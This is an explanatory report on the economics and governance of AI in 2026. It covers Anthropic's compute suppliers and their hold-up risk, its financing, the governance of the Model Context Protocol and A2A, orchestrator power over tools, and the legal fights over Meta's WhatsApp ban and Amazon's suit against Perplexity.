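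Some evidence suggests that the first worry is realistic. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google is so short of capacity that it also rents from SpaceX, for $920 million a month. Google has also reportedly capped Meta's use of Gemini. If a new Google data centre opens late, Google will have to decide whether its own researchers or Anthropic's should wait.

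The suppliers' investments often come in instalments. Amazon put in $5 billion in April 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reaches certain milestones. Microsoft pledged up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion in November 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets and that Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12%.

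These shares give their holders little control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies its "strategic business partners" as the main holders of a class of non-voting shares. A company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of the board.

Owning shares in Anthropic gives a supplier some reason to treat it well, but this protects Anthropic much better against a sudden cut-off than against higher prices. Suppose a supplier owns 12% of Anthropic and charges it an extra $1 billion. If Anthropic's value falls by the same amount, the supplier loses $120 million on its shares and is still $880 million ahead. But if the supplier withdrew its chips and Anthropic's value fell by $100 billion as a result, the supplier would lose $12 billion on its shares.

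The prospectus accounts describe SpaceX, by contrast, as a supplier to Anthropic rather than an investor. SpaceX develops its own Grok models and is buying the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Musk has also been openly hostile to Anthropic, as the headline of IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) shows. If SpaceX decided to give up the rent and use the chips itself, it would have no Anthropic shares that could lose value as a result.

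### How a supplier can exploit a customer that has settled in

Once a buyer has adapted its business to one supplier, that supplier can charge it more, which economists call hold-up. Suppose an AI developer rents a block of chips for $10 billion a year. Its supplier can't charge more because another supplier offers equally good chips at the same price. The developer then spends a year tuning its software for its supplier's chips, so switching would now cost it $3 billion in engineers' time and lost sales. When the contract comes up for renewal, the supplier can charge almost $13 billion for the next year, and the developer will still be better off paying than switching.

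Hold-up can do harm even if the supplier never raises its price. A developer that sees the danger may tune its software for the supplier's chips less than it should, or keep some of its work on less suitable chips.

Time is probably a bigger problem for Anthropic than software. Anthropic usually contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead, but SpaceX can end its contract with only 90 days' notice, so a replacement ordered that day could arrive 9 to 15 months too late. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute. At that rate, $3.1 billion of compute a month corresponds to about $5.3 billion of monthly revenue. Anthropic would lose much less than this, because it could move chips from research to customers and buy some capacity at short notice. But it might still accept a steep price rise to avoid the loss.

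Anthropic protects itself in part with software that can spread work across Trainium, TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. It told investors that this took "years of significant investment to build." The software lowers the $3 billion in the example, because a team that already runs its models on four kinds of chip has less to rewrite when it leaves one. Anthropic also has smaller suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, lists a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky from TeraWulf and a reported $6.8 billion deal with CoreWeave. Forkast adds a $10 billion, six-year agreement for a hydro-powered site in Norway. But in a shortage like that of spring 2026, these suppliers may all be full at once.

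Long contracts protect Anthropic better against price increases than against late delivery. Google and Amazon have sold it capacity until 2033 and 2036 respectively, and neither can change the terms on its own partway through. But Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others would arrive later than planned. Anthropic may cancel any block that Microsoft fails to deliver, but it would still lack the chips it wants. The Google and Microsoft contracts end within about a month of each other in mid-2033, when Anthropic may have to renegotiate both.

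The suppliers need Anthropic too. Its $110 billion commitment is about 19% of the future business that Amazon's cloud division had under contract at the end of September. SpaceX depends on Anthropic even more. One unnamed customer brought in 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, about $5.0 billion, and *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the customer is Anthropic. SpaceX told the SEC in June that it could "easily" redeploy the capacity if the agreements ended. That claim was more convincing at $1.25 billion a month, with the whole industry short of chips, than at $3.1 billion a month with rents falling. Musk dislikes Anthropic, but this has evidently not stopped SpaceX from doing business with it. He says the company wants another 10 GW, according to *Musk* (Seyfferth, 2026).

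Hold-up looks like a modest risk with the three cloud companies and a serious one with SpaceX from early 2027. The cloud companies could still put their own models first when new capacity arrives. An outsider would have trouble telling this apart from an ordinary construction delay.

### Can Anthropic and its suppliers find the money?

Hutcheson (2026) uses Anthropic as a case study in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, which Epoch AI published in November 2026. Hutcheson concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in the computing power used for frontier models.

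Anthropic's own accounts support this for the next year or two. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The share sale then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79 billion of that went to Anthropic before fees, and the rest went to existing shareholders. Anthropic's September holdings and its proceeds from the sale total about three times the $70.7 billion due by September 2027.

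Later payments look harder to meet, with another $381 billion due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year. If Anthropic still spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, three times its rate in the third quarter. Its revenue has grown much faster than that so far. But Kahn points out that Anthropic's commitments are fixed even though its customers can leave at any time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans for growth near the tenth percentile of what it thinks possible, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

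In its prospectus's risk factors, Anthropic warned that some of its suppliers depend on outside money to buy chips, and that without it, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered." About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, nearly a quarter, is in arrangements that have termination rights or depend on conditions such as a supplier's ability to raise money. The cloud company Nscale has promised only its best efforts to find financing, and $34.9 billion of the commitment to Lambda, another supplier, lapses if Lambda can't secure the lease on its building. Anthropic expects to pay $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by September 2027.

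Lenders had become more cautious by then. Parekh reports that new borrowing for AI worldwide fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September. Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips*, describes growing fear and exasperation among lenders. Musk predicted that many neoclouds would fail, which would benefit SpaceX. Hutcheson's conclusion can still hold because it concerns the immediate future and because Anthropic is unusually rich. But if credit stays tight, the small cloud companies are likely to suffer first, leaving Anthropic more dependent on Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX.

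Anthropic's suppliers also help finance it. Forlini counts up to $42 billion of potential financing from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Broadcom's financing covers rent on its own chips at 9% interest, which Anthropic can add to the debt instead of paying in cash. If the interest compounds yearly, each $1 billion of postponed rent becomes $1.54 billion after five years. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that Broadcom has also agreed to absorb losses if Anthropic defaults on a separate $63 billion chip lease that banks and the investment firm Blackstone are funding. A default would hurt Broadcom badly, so it has good reason to be patient if Anthropic struggles to pay.

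### OpenAI and the next newcomer

OpenAI also rents computing power from a rival, Microsoft, which held about 27% of its shares in October 2025. That month, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. It also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave, which don't sell frontier models, and this may reduce its exposure to rivals. But Oracle has borrowed heavily, and lenders have become wary of it.

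A newcomer would need much more money to enter the market than it would have a year earlier. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in all of 2025, when its revenue was $4.6 billion, and investors covered the gap. Matching Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026 for a full year would take about $40 billion. A newcomer would also lack Anthropic's supplier loans, its software for switching between chips, and its years of capacity already under contract. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, interviewed in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026), expects Anthropic and OpenAI to outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip.

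SpaceX's experience fits this forecast. It had its own frontier models and two of the largest data centres in the world, and few newcomers could start with as much. Yet 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) reports that SpaceX described the Anthropic deal in its prospectus as a way to make money from idle capacity. At least in 2026, a competitor could use those chips more profitably than SpaceX could.

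## The Model Context Protocol and who governs it

An AI company can have plenty of chips and still be unable to connect its agent to a haulier's booking system. Most leading assistants can now reach such systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a set of rules for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Anthropic created MCP and gave it to a foundation in December 2025, and anyone may use it for free. But the maker of an assistant that uses MCP still has a lot of influence over which tools the assistant chooses to call.

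### How an agent calls a tool

Suppose the furniture shop's haulier wants to take bookings from AI agents. It sets up an MCP server, a program that offers the haulier's functions as tools. The shop owner's assistant contains an MCP client, which exchanges messages with the server. The steps below follow *Tools* (2026), a page of the Model Context Protocol specification that uses a weather lookup tool as its example.

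1. The client asks the server for a list of its tools. The server returns an entry for each one, in this case just "book_delivery".
2. The entry contains a description in plain language, such as "Book a lorry for up to 12 pallets", and a list of the inputs the tool needs: two addresses, a date and the number of pallets. The assistant passes this to its model along with the owner's request. The model decides to use the tool and fills in the inputs.
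3. The assistant shows the owner what it is about to book and asks for permission.
4. The client sends the tool's name and the inputs to the server.
5. The server makes the booking and returns the result, perhaps a price and a collection time, which the model uses to plan its next step.

The server can also return an error or a question. If the model submits a date in the past, the server returns a message explaining the mistake, and the model can try again. If the haulier needs to know whether the shop has a loading dock, the assistant passes the question to the owner, and the client resends the request with her answer.

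The specification fixes the form of these messages, so the haulier can write a single server that works with every assistant that supports MCP. It also requires the server to check inputs, control access and limit how often callers can use a tool. But it states only that a human "should" always be able to refuse a call, and in technical standards "should" means a strong recommendation rather than a requirement.

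The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no rule for choosing between tools that do the same job. Suppose three hauliers run MCP servers, and each has a tool called "book_delivery". The specification recommends that the assistant tell them apart, for example by adding a unique server identifier to the front of each tool's name, but it leaves open which haulier should get the order. According to the official documentation, MCP "does not dictate how AI applications use LLMs", the large language models behind assistants. The choice of haulier is up to the orchestrator, the agent or assistant that receives the user's request and calls outside tools.

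The orchestrator's choice begins before the model picks a tool. Somebody has to connect the assistant to a haulier's server, and this may be the owner, her employer or the assistant's maker. The assistant's software then decides which of the connected tools to describe to the model. This matters more as the lists grow, because each description uses tokens. Ross Williams, an engineering director at the company Aqfer, reports that one of MCP's inventors, David Soria Parra, called overloaded lists a problem for the client, not the protocol. Anthropic's Claude Code now loads a description only when the model needs it, which Williams says cuts token use by about 85%. But a haulier can then be connected and working and still lose the order because the model never received its tool's description.

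Users need the orchestrator to have some of this discretion because a malicious server can describe its tools falsely. The specification requires clients to distrust certain claims about a tool unless they come from a trusted server. But the shop owner can't easily tell whether her assistant ignored a haulier because its server looked unsafe or because the assistant's maker preferred another haulier.

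### From an Anthropic project to a shared standard

MCP began as an internal project at Anthropic, which released it as open source in November 2024. Within about a year, OpenAI supported it in ChatGPT, Google in Gemini and Microsoft in Copilot, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). By then the protocol had 10,000 active servers, and its software kits (ready-made code for building clients and servers) had over 97 million downloads a month, according to the project's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2025).

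Competitors had a good reason to adopt the Model Context Protocol, since it saves them from building a separate connection to every service. If six assistants each built their own connections to 10,000 services, they would need 60,000 connections. With a shared protocol, each assistant and each service implements the protocol once, for a total of 10,006 implementations. A seventh assistant adds only one more, instead of 10,000 new connections, so the protocol is especially valuable to newcomers.

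Use has grown quickly since. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month, but downloads are a poor measure of use because automated systems fetch the same code repeatedly. Tool calls are a better measure, and calls through OpenAI reached 98 times their January level by August, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

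On 9 December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which took over the project's administration. The foundation is a fund within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects. Anthropic founded the Agentic AI Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents, and Block contributed goose, an open-source agent.

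The same foundation now hosts Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025. MCP connects an agent to tools, while A2A connects agents to one another. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents use the card to send it tasks. The shop's assistant could pass the whole delivery to the haulier's agent, which would plan the route and report back. Huawei already uses A2A to connect Celia, its phone assistant, with agents inside apps.

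A2A first moved from Google to the general portfolio of the Linux Foundation, which launched it as a project in June 2025 (Linux Foundation, 2025). IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A two months later. A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026, according to the foundation's announcement, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that the foundation had over 250 members by then.

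### Who runs the foundation

Members' dues and board rights in the Agentic AI Foundation depend on their membership class. The table shows the dues and rights that the foundation publishes.

| Class | Dues for existing Linux Foundation members | Dues for others | Seats on the governing board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | $370,000 | One each; limited to eight members and now closed |
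| Gold | $200,000 | $220,000 | A shared seat, filled by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | $10,000 to $95,000 | None listed |
| Associate (approved nonprofits, universities and public bodies) | Free | Free | None, and no vote |

The eight founding Platinum members were Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page lists a representative from each except Block, plus Zhong Wu of Shopify in the Gold seat. Anthropic therefore sits on the board with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which rent chips to it and own shares in it.

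David Nalley, a director at AWS and former president of the Apache Software Foundation, has chaired the board since February 2026. When the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced his appointment, it had 36 Gold members. They share one board seat, although at the lower list price they would pay $7.2 million in total, compared with $2.8 million from the Platinum members.

A Technical Committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. It has one representative from each Platinum member, though anyone can watch its meetings (Nalley 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). Working groups on subjects such as security and identity are open to members of every class.

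This arrangement drew criticism as soon as the foundation opened. On a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium, the developer Melvin Carvalho wrote that it looked like "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, replied that such fees mostly pay the salaries of administrators and managers, and noted that the Consortium itself and the Eclipse Foundation also charge fees. Carvalho's criticism is fair when applied to the board, because a start-up has no realistic way to win a permanent seat. The board controls the budget, the recruitment of members and the admission of new projects, but MCP's maintainers keep full autonomy over its technical direction.

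### Who can change the specification

Anthropic announced that MCP's existing governance would remain unchanged after the donation. Ordinary maintainers look after parts of the project, such as the software development kit for one programming language. Core maintainers steer the specification and vote on proposals to change it. Two lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove core maintainers. MCP's governance document describes their role with the phrase "benevolent dictator for life", which open-source projects often use for someone with this kind of authority.

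Both lead maintainers work for Anthropic. Den Delimarsky joined Soria Parra in the role in April 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The six other core maintainers include Paul Carleton of Anthropic. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026), they also include Clare Liguori of AWS, Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft and Nick Cooper of OpenAI.

The rules reserve no seats for companies. Maintainers hold their positions as individuals and keep them if they change jobs. The Model Context Protocol project says this is partly to "prevent capture by any single organization", but the only two people with a veto currently work for the same organisation.

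The other maintainers would have trouble changing this. An amendment to the governance rules needs votes from two-thirds of the core maintainers, which means six of the eight. Two of the eight are leads, so the other six could pass an amendment without them only if all six voted for it. But only a lead maintainer can propose an amendment, and LF Projects, LLC, the Linux Foundation company that hosts the project, must also approve it.

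The open licence limits the leads' power. Anyone may copy the specification, change it and publish the result, so if Anthropic's staff changed MCP to favour Claude, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could continue with their own version. A split would burden everyone who had built a server, but the threat is credible because these companies run several of the most popular assistants. The leads have also brought competitors' staff into the core group, including Liguori in April.

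The MCP release of 28 July 2026 gives some idea of how much power the maintainers have. Earlier versions kept a continuing session between client and server. The new version drops sessions and puts everything the server needs into each request, so any of a company's machines can answer it. Large services wanted this change, but developers who had relied on sessions had to rewrite parts of their software. The maintainers also marked several older features for removal and promised they would keep working for at least twelve months. Managers at AWS, Google and Microsoft praised the release in statements on the project's blog, where complaints would be unlikely to appear.

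### The name, the specification and the products

Owning the MCP name, controlling the specification and controlling the popular assistants are separate powers. When Anthropic "gave away" MCP, it did not give up all its influence, and the foundation did not gain control over how agents use tools.

A trademark owner can stop a company from selling an incompatible product under the protected name, but not from using the same message formats under another name. MCP's governance document refers users of the name to the trademark guidelines of LF Projects. The trademark protects developers from confusion, and it would matter most if the project split, because both sides might want to call their version MCP.

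The two lead maintainers control the specification, so they have the final say on what counts as correct MCP. But they can't force anyone to adopt it. If they added a feature that ChatGPT didn't support, few hauliers would build it into their servers.

The makers of the most used assistants decide which features work in practice. OpenAI, for instance, had developed its own software kit for apps inside ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic then combined it with a community project to create MCP Apps, an official extension that lets tools display forms and charts in a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude, goose and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code all support it. Nalley presents the extension as an early success of neutral governance, which is partly fair, since two competitors agreed on a standard within weeks of the foundation's launch. But it also shows that a company with a popular product can shape the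 specification even if it has no veto.

Email works similarly. Nobody needs permission to send a message that follows the email protocols, but the recipient's mail program sorts it into the inbox or the spam folder.

### The case that open governance removes the choke point

Supporters of the foundation argue that companies can build on MCP and A2A without depending on a competitor. Dane Knecht, Cloudflare's chief technology officer, said open standards let anyone build agents "without the fear of vendor lock-in". In its announcement about A2A, the foundation wrote that when one company owns a basic component, everyone who relies on it has to accept that company's plans and release dates. A2A's more than 150 partner organisations include direct competitors, and the foundation doubts they would keep working together if one of them were in charge.

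They also expect more competition between assistants and between models. Google's Richard Seroter spoke of "giving the community real choices". Mazin Gilbert, the foundation's executive director, told Axios that companies want the whole set of technologies to be open, not just one protocol. If every part connects in a standard way, a business that finds its model too expensive can replace it and keep its tools.

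Most of the people who argue this are employed by the foundation or its members, but much of their argument is right. The haulier needs no licence from Anthropic to run an MCP server, and Anthropic can't withdraw the version it has already released. If one assistant drops the haulier, the haulier's server still works with the others. Buyers of Nvidia's chips have no such freedom with CUDA. The protocol itself is therefore a weak choke point. Substitutes exist, and the companies best placed to create another one already help to run MCP.

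Customers can also take over the orchestrator's job. A large company might run goose, which works with any language model, and decide which tools are available to its agents. The foundation hosts another project, agentgateway, that lets companies set rules for the traffic between agents and tools. A small furniture shop is more likely to accept whatever its assistant offers.

### What an orchestrator can still do to a tool

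Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) reply in *Going Headless?* that open protocols leave most of the orchestrator's power intact. Their paper advises companies that sell AI products for a particular profession, such as law or accounting. Investors have urged these companies to "go headless", meaning to give up their own user interfaces and offer their expertise as tools for general-purpose agents. An orchestrator may bring them hundreds of millions of potential users, but it also comes between them and their customers.

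The paper's central idea is platform envelopment, in which a platform absorbs a partner's function into its own product and draws on the customers they share. Suppose a freight-comparison site offers its price search to assistants through MCP. It handles 100,000 bookings a month, earns $5 on each, and gets 70% of them through one assistant. The assistant's maker then builds its own price comparison and sends half of its users' requests there. The site loses 35,000 bookings and $175,000 a month, even though its MCP server still works and nobody has broken a rule.

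The assistant's maker could do similar damage without building anything. It could rank the site below a competitor, make the competitor the default, or support an extension to the protocol that suits the competitor better. Any of these would divert bookings, and the site might notice only a drop in calls. Hydari and Muzaffar write, "The interface is portable; the economic position may not be."

An orchestrator's maker can also learn from the tools the orchestrator calls. It can see what users ask for, which tool the orchestrator chose, where the job failed and whether the user accepted the answer. With enough of these records, the maker could train its own model to do the work. Hydari and Muzaffar note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exclude business customers' data from training by default, which limits this danger. Consumer accounts often have weaker protection. Even without training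 on the data, the maker can use it to identify popular tools that would be worth replacing.

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, develop the same argument for an academic audience. They argue that a protocol can standardise how an agent calls a tool, but the orchestrator still allocates demand. They also explain why some tools should be much safer from replacement than others. An orchestrator can readily take over a task, such as extracting figures from an invoice, if errors are easy to spot and responsibility for the result can pass to somebody else. An audit is harder to replace because the client needs evidence, a review and the signature of a professional who will answer for the conclusion.

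By this reasoning, the freight-comparison site is in more danger than the haulier. A model can compare prices, and the shop owner can check the result in a minute. The haulier has lorries, drivers and insurance, which an AI company can't copy by studying its customers' requests. An orchestrator could still rank the haulier lower or use competing hauliers to bargain down its rate.

Both papers are theoretical, and since they have the same two authors, the second is not independent support for the first. They draw on established research about platforms and work through examples, but they don't measure how often orchestrators copy or demote tools. The best real case in *Going Headless?* is OpenAI's 2023 plugin programme, which let companies such as Wolfram offer tools inside ChatGPT until OpenAI unilaterally ended it. The case shows that an orchestrator can drop its partners' tools, but since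 the programme was OpenAI's own scheme and not an open protocol, it doesn't show that partners would be hurt as much under MCP. A company with an MCP server could at least offer the same tool to another assistant right away.

The argument also depends on the user not minding which tool the assistant picks. A shop owner who has used the same haulier for ten years can ask for it by name, and an assistant that kept booking someone else would soon annoy her. Orchestrators probably have the most influence over purchases where the customer has no favourite, and over new companies that customers don't yet know.

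Researchers could test part of this by giving an assistant two tools that do the same job equally well, then varying the order of the list, the wording of the descriptions and the names of the owners. If the assistant kept choosing its maker's tool throughout, that would be good evidence of favouritism. If its choices followed the wording instead, sellers could win orders by tailoring their descriptions to models, and the maker would have less control over the choice than Hydari and Muzaffar fear.

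Real orders are harder to study from outside. OpenAI's 98-fold increase in tool calls is a total, with no breakdown by recipient. The haulier can count the calls that reach its own server, but it has no record of the customers whose assistants chose another haulier.

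## Platforms that block or charge outside AI agents: WhatsApp and Amazon

An assistant's maker can steer orders away from a business such as a haulier, but the business can also refuse to deal with the assistant. Some large platforms have begun to refuse. In October 2025 Meta banned other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp, and it later offered to readmit them for a fee. The European Commission has ordered Meta to restore free access. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose browser agent shopped on Amazon for its users. Amazon lost its first argument on appeal in the United States, but that ruling doesn't require it to admit anyone's agent.

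### Meta's ban on rival assistants

Businesses can connect their systems to the WhatsApp for Business API to chat with customers on WhatsApp. A furniture shop, for example, could use it to answer questions about deliveries. Until October 2025, Meta's terms also let AI companies use the API to offer general-purpose assistants, which answer questions on any subject. People could message ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke in WhatsApp.

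On 15 October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to ban companies whose product was an AI assistant, effective 15 January 2026. Only Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed on WhatsApp. A furniture shop could still use AI to answer its customers, because the assistant was not the product it sold.

The maker of Poke complained to the European Commission, as did the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish competitor, according to GDN Online. The Commission opened an investigation on 4 December (Kirkwood, 2026, *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law*). The investigation excluded Italy at first because the Italian competition authority already had its own case. Later that month, the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban in Italy.

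The Commission sent Meta formal objections on 9 February 2026. On 4 March, Meta replaced the ban with a fee. According to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026), on 15 April the Commission objected to the fee as well and extended its case to Italy, and it held a hearing on 5 May. On 9 June it gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October, including free access.

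The order is an interim measure, which the Commission may impose before finishing an investigation if it finds that a company has broken competition law "at first sight" and that waiting would risk serious and irreparable harm. The Commission seldom uses this power and had last used it in 2019, against Broadcom. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's vice-president for competition, defended its use here by arguing that AI markets move fast, and that a final decision might come after most people had settled on an assistant and the smaller companies had left the market. She concedes in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that earlier authorities may have acted too slowly against dominant technology companies.

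The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) argues that Meta has probably dominated consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023, and that it refused access to infrastructure it had developed for other companies and previously opened to them. EU law usually lets even a dominant company keep its facilities to itself unless competitors can't do without them. But in a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this strict test does not apply to a platform that its owner built for others to use.

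Meta argued that AI companies didn't need WhatsApp, that their assistants strained its systems, and that the fee had restored real access. The Commission rejected all three arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The first argument is somewhat persuasive for OpenAI, whose users can open ChatGPT's own app or website. It is much weaker for a start-up whose assistant works mainly through messaging apps, since each customer would have to install and learn a new app. The ban therefore probably did the most harm to start-ups like these, which were the least able to threaten Meta.

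Meta said it would appeal. The order applies only in Europe and lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first. After the five days had passed, the law firm Steptoe noted in *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* that nobody had publicly confirmed the return of free access. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and charge penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. Based on Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion, the fine could reach about $20 billion and the penalties about $27 million a day.

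### When a fee amounts to a ban

Ribera called Meta's fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" but gave no figures, as Chan (2026) pointed out in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. A hypothetical example shows how a fee of a few cents per message could be unsustainable.

Suppose an assistant has a million users on WhatsApp and sends each of them 10 messages a day, or 300 a month. If Meta charges 5 cents a message, the assistant's maker owes it $15 million a month. If one user in twenty pays $10 a month and the rest pay nothing, the maker earns $500,000 a month, a thirtieth of what it owes. Even at 1 cent a message, the bill would be $3 million. The maker could afford at most a sixth of a cent per message, and that would leave nothing to pay for the AI model. Adding users wouldn't close the gap, because the bill and the revenue both rise in proportion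 to the number of users.

The same 5 cents would matter little to the furniture shop. If it sends a customer 20 messages and sells her a $500 table, it has paid Meta $1. A uniform price per message can therefore look fair and still exclude one kind of business, in this case Meta AI's competitors. Meta could ignore such a fee for Meta AI because it would be paying itself.

A fee amounts to a ban if a well-run competitor could not pay it and stay in business. Regulators can also compare the fee with the platform's costs. A text message is a tiny amount of data, and the Commission wasn't persuaded by Meta's claims about the pressure on its systems. If carrying an assistant's messages did cost Meta several cents each, the fee would reflect a real expense, and free access would force Meta to carry other companies' assistants at a loss.

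Meta's best reply is that the order is unfair. It told Chan that the Commission had let OpenAI and other giant companies use a paid product for free, "subsidized by the many European companies that pay." The order does help OpenAI as well as the start-ups. But it also returns Meta to terms that Meta chose, under which WhatsApp's "service messages", a business's replies to customers who write first, were free. A more serious worry is that a company that has to keep an interface open because it once opened it may decide not to open the next one.

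### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in AI assistant. A customer can sign in to her Amazon account in Comet and ask the assistant to buy printer paper. The assistant reads the page, picks a product and clicks through the checkout, much as she would.

Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop an earlier shopping agent about a year before suing. Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Amazon then sued in federal court in California under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against breaking into computers, and a similar state law. It alleged that Perplexity did not disclose when Comet was shopping for a person and had refused to stop.

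Perplexity answered that people are free to choose their own AI and that an agent should be able to do on a website whatever its user may do there. It also made a narrower argument about the word "access" in the 1986 law. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), it argued that Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers and that the company itself had not.

The narrower argument decided the appeal, but it failed in the first court. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction, which barred Comet's agent from Amazon while the case continued. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* reports that she found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation. On this view, a customer's permission is not enough. A 2016 precedent, Facebook v. Power Ventures, supported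 Amazon. In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a company broke the law by entering Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the account holders had agreed.

The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and others asked the court to side with Perplexity. Mozilla has an interest in the question because a browser is also software that visits websites for its user.

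On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the judges held that Comet's assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes," so they had to decide who was using it. On the evidence before the court, the customer's browser communicated with Amazon's servers and Perplexity did not, so the customer accessed them. In Power Ventures, by contrast, the company had entered Facebook's computers itself.

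The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals. The court added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Perplexity won less than it had asked for. The court accepted that the customer, not Perplexity, visits Amazon, but not that an agent inherits all of its user's rights. It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." A footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, points out that the ruling could expose customers to legal claims instead. He also expects courts to look closely at how much an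 agent's maker does for its users, since a maker that does too much may count as the one accessing the site.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the ruling in place. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove that Perplexity's servers played a bigger role than the judges believed, it could weaken the factual basis of their ruling. The contract claim avoids the argument about "access", but Amazon would have to show that its terms bind Perplexity or that Perplexity is responsible when customers break them.

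### The block on Muse

Amazon blocked Meta's new agent, Muse, which also offered to shop for its users, without waiting for a court to act. Amazon had asked Meta to remove it from the service, and Meta declined. The block began on the evening of Sunday, 20 September, and Bishop (2026) first reported it that night in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon got a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating the conditions they had accepted.

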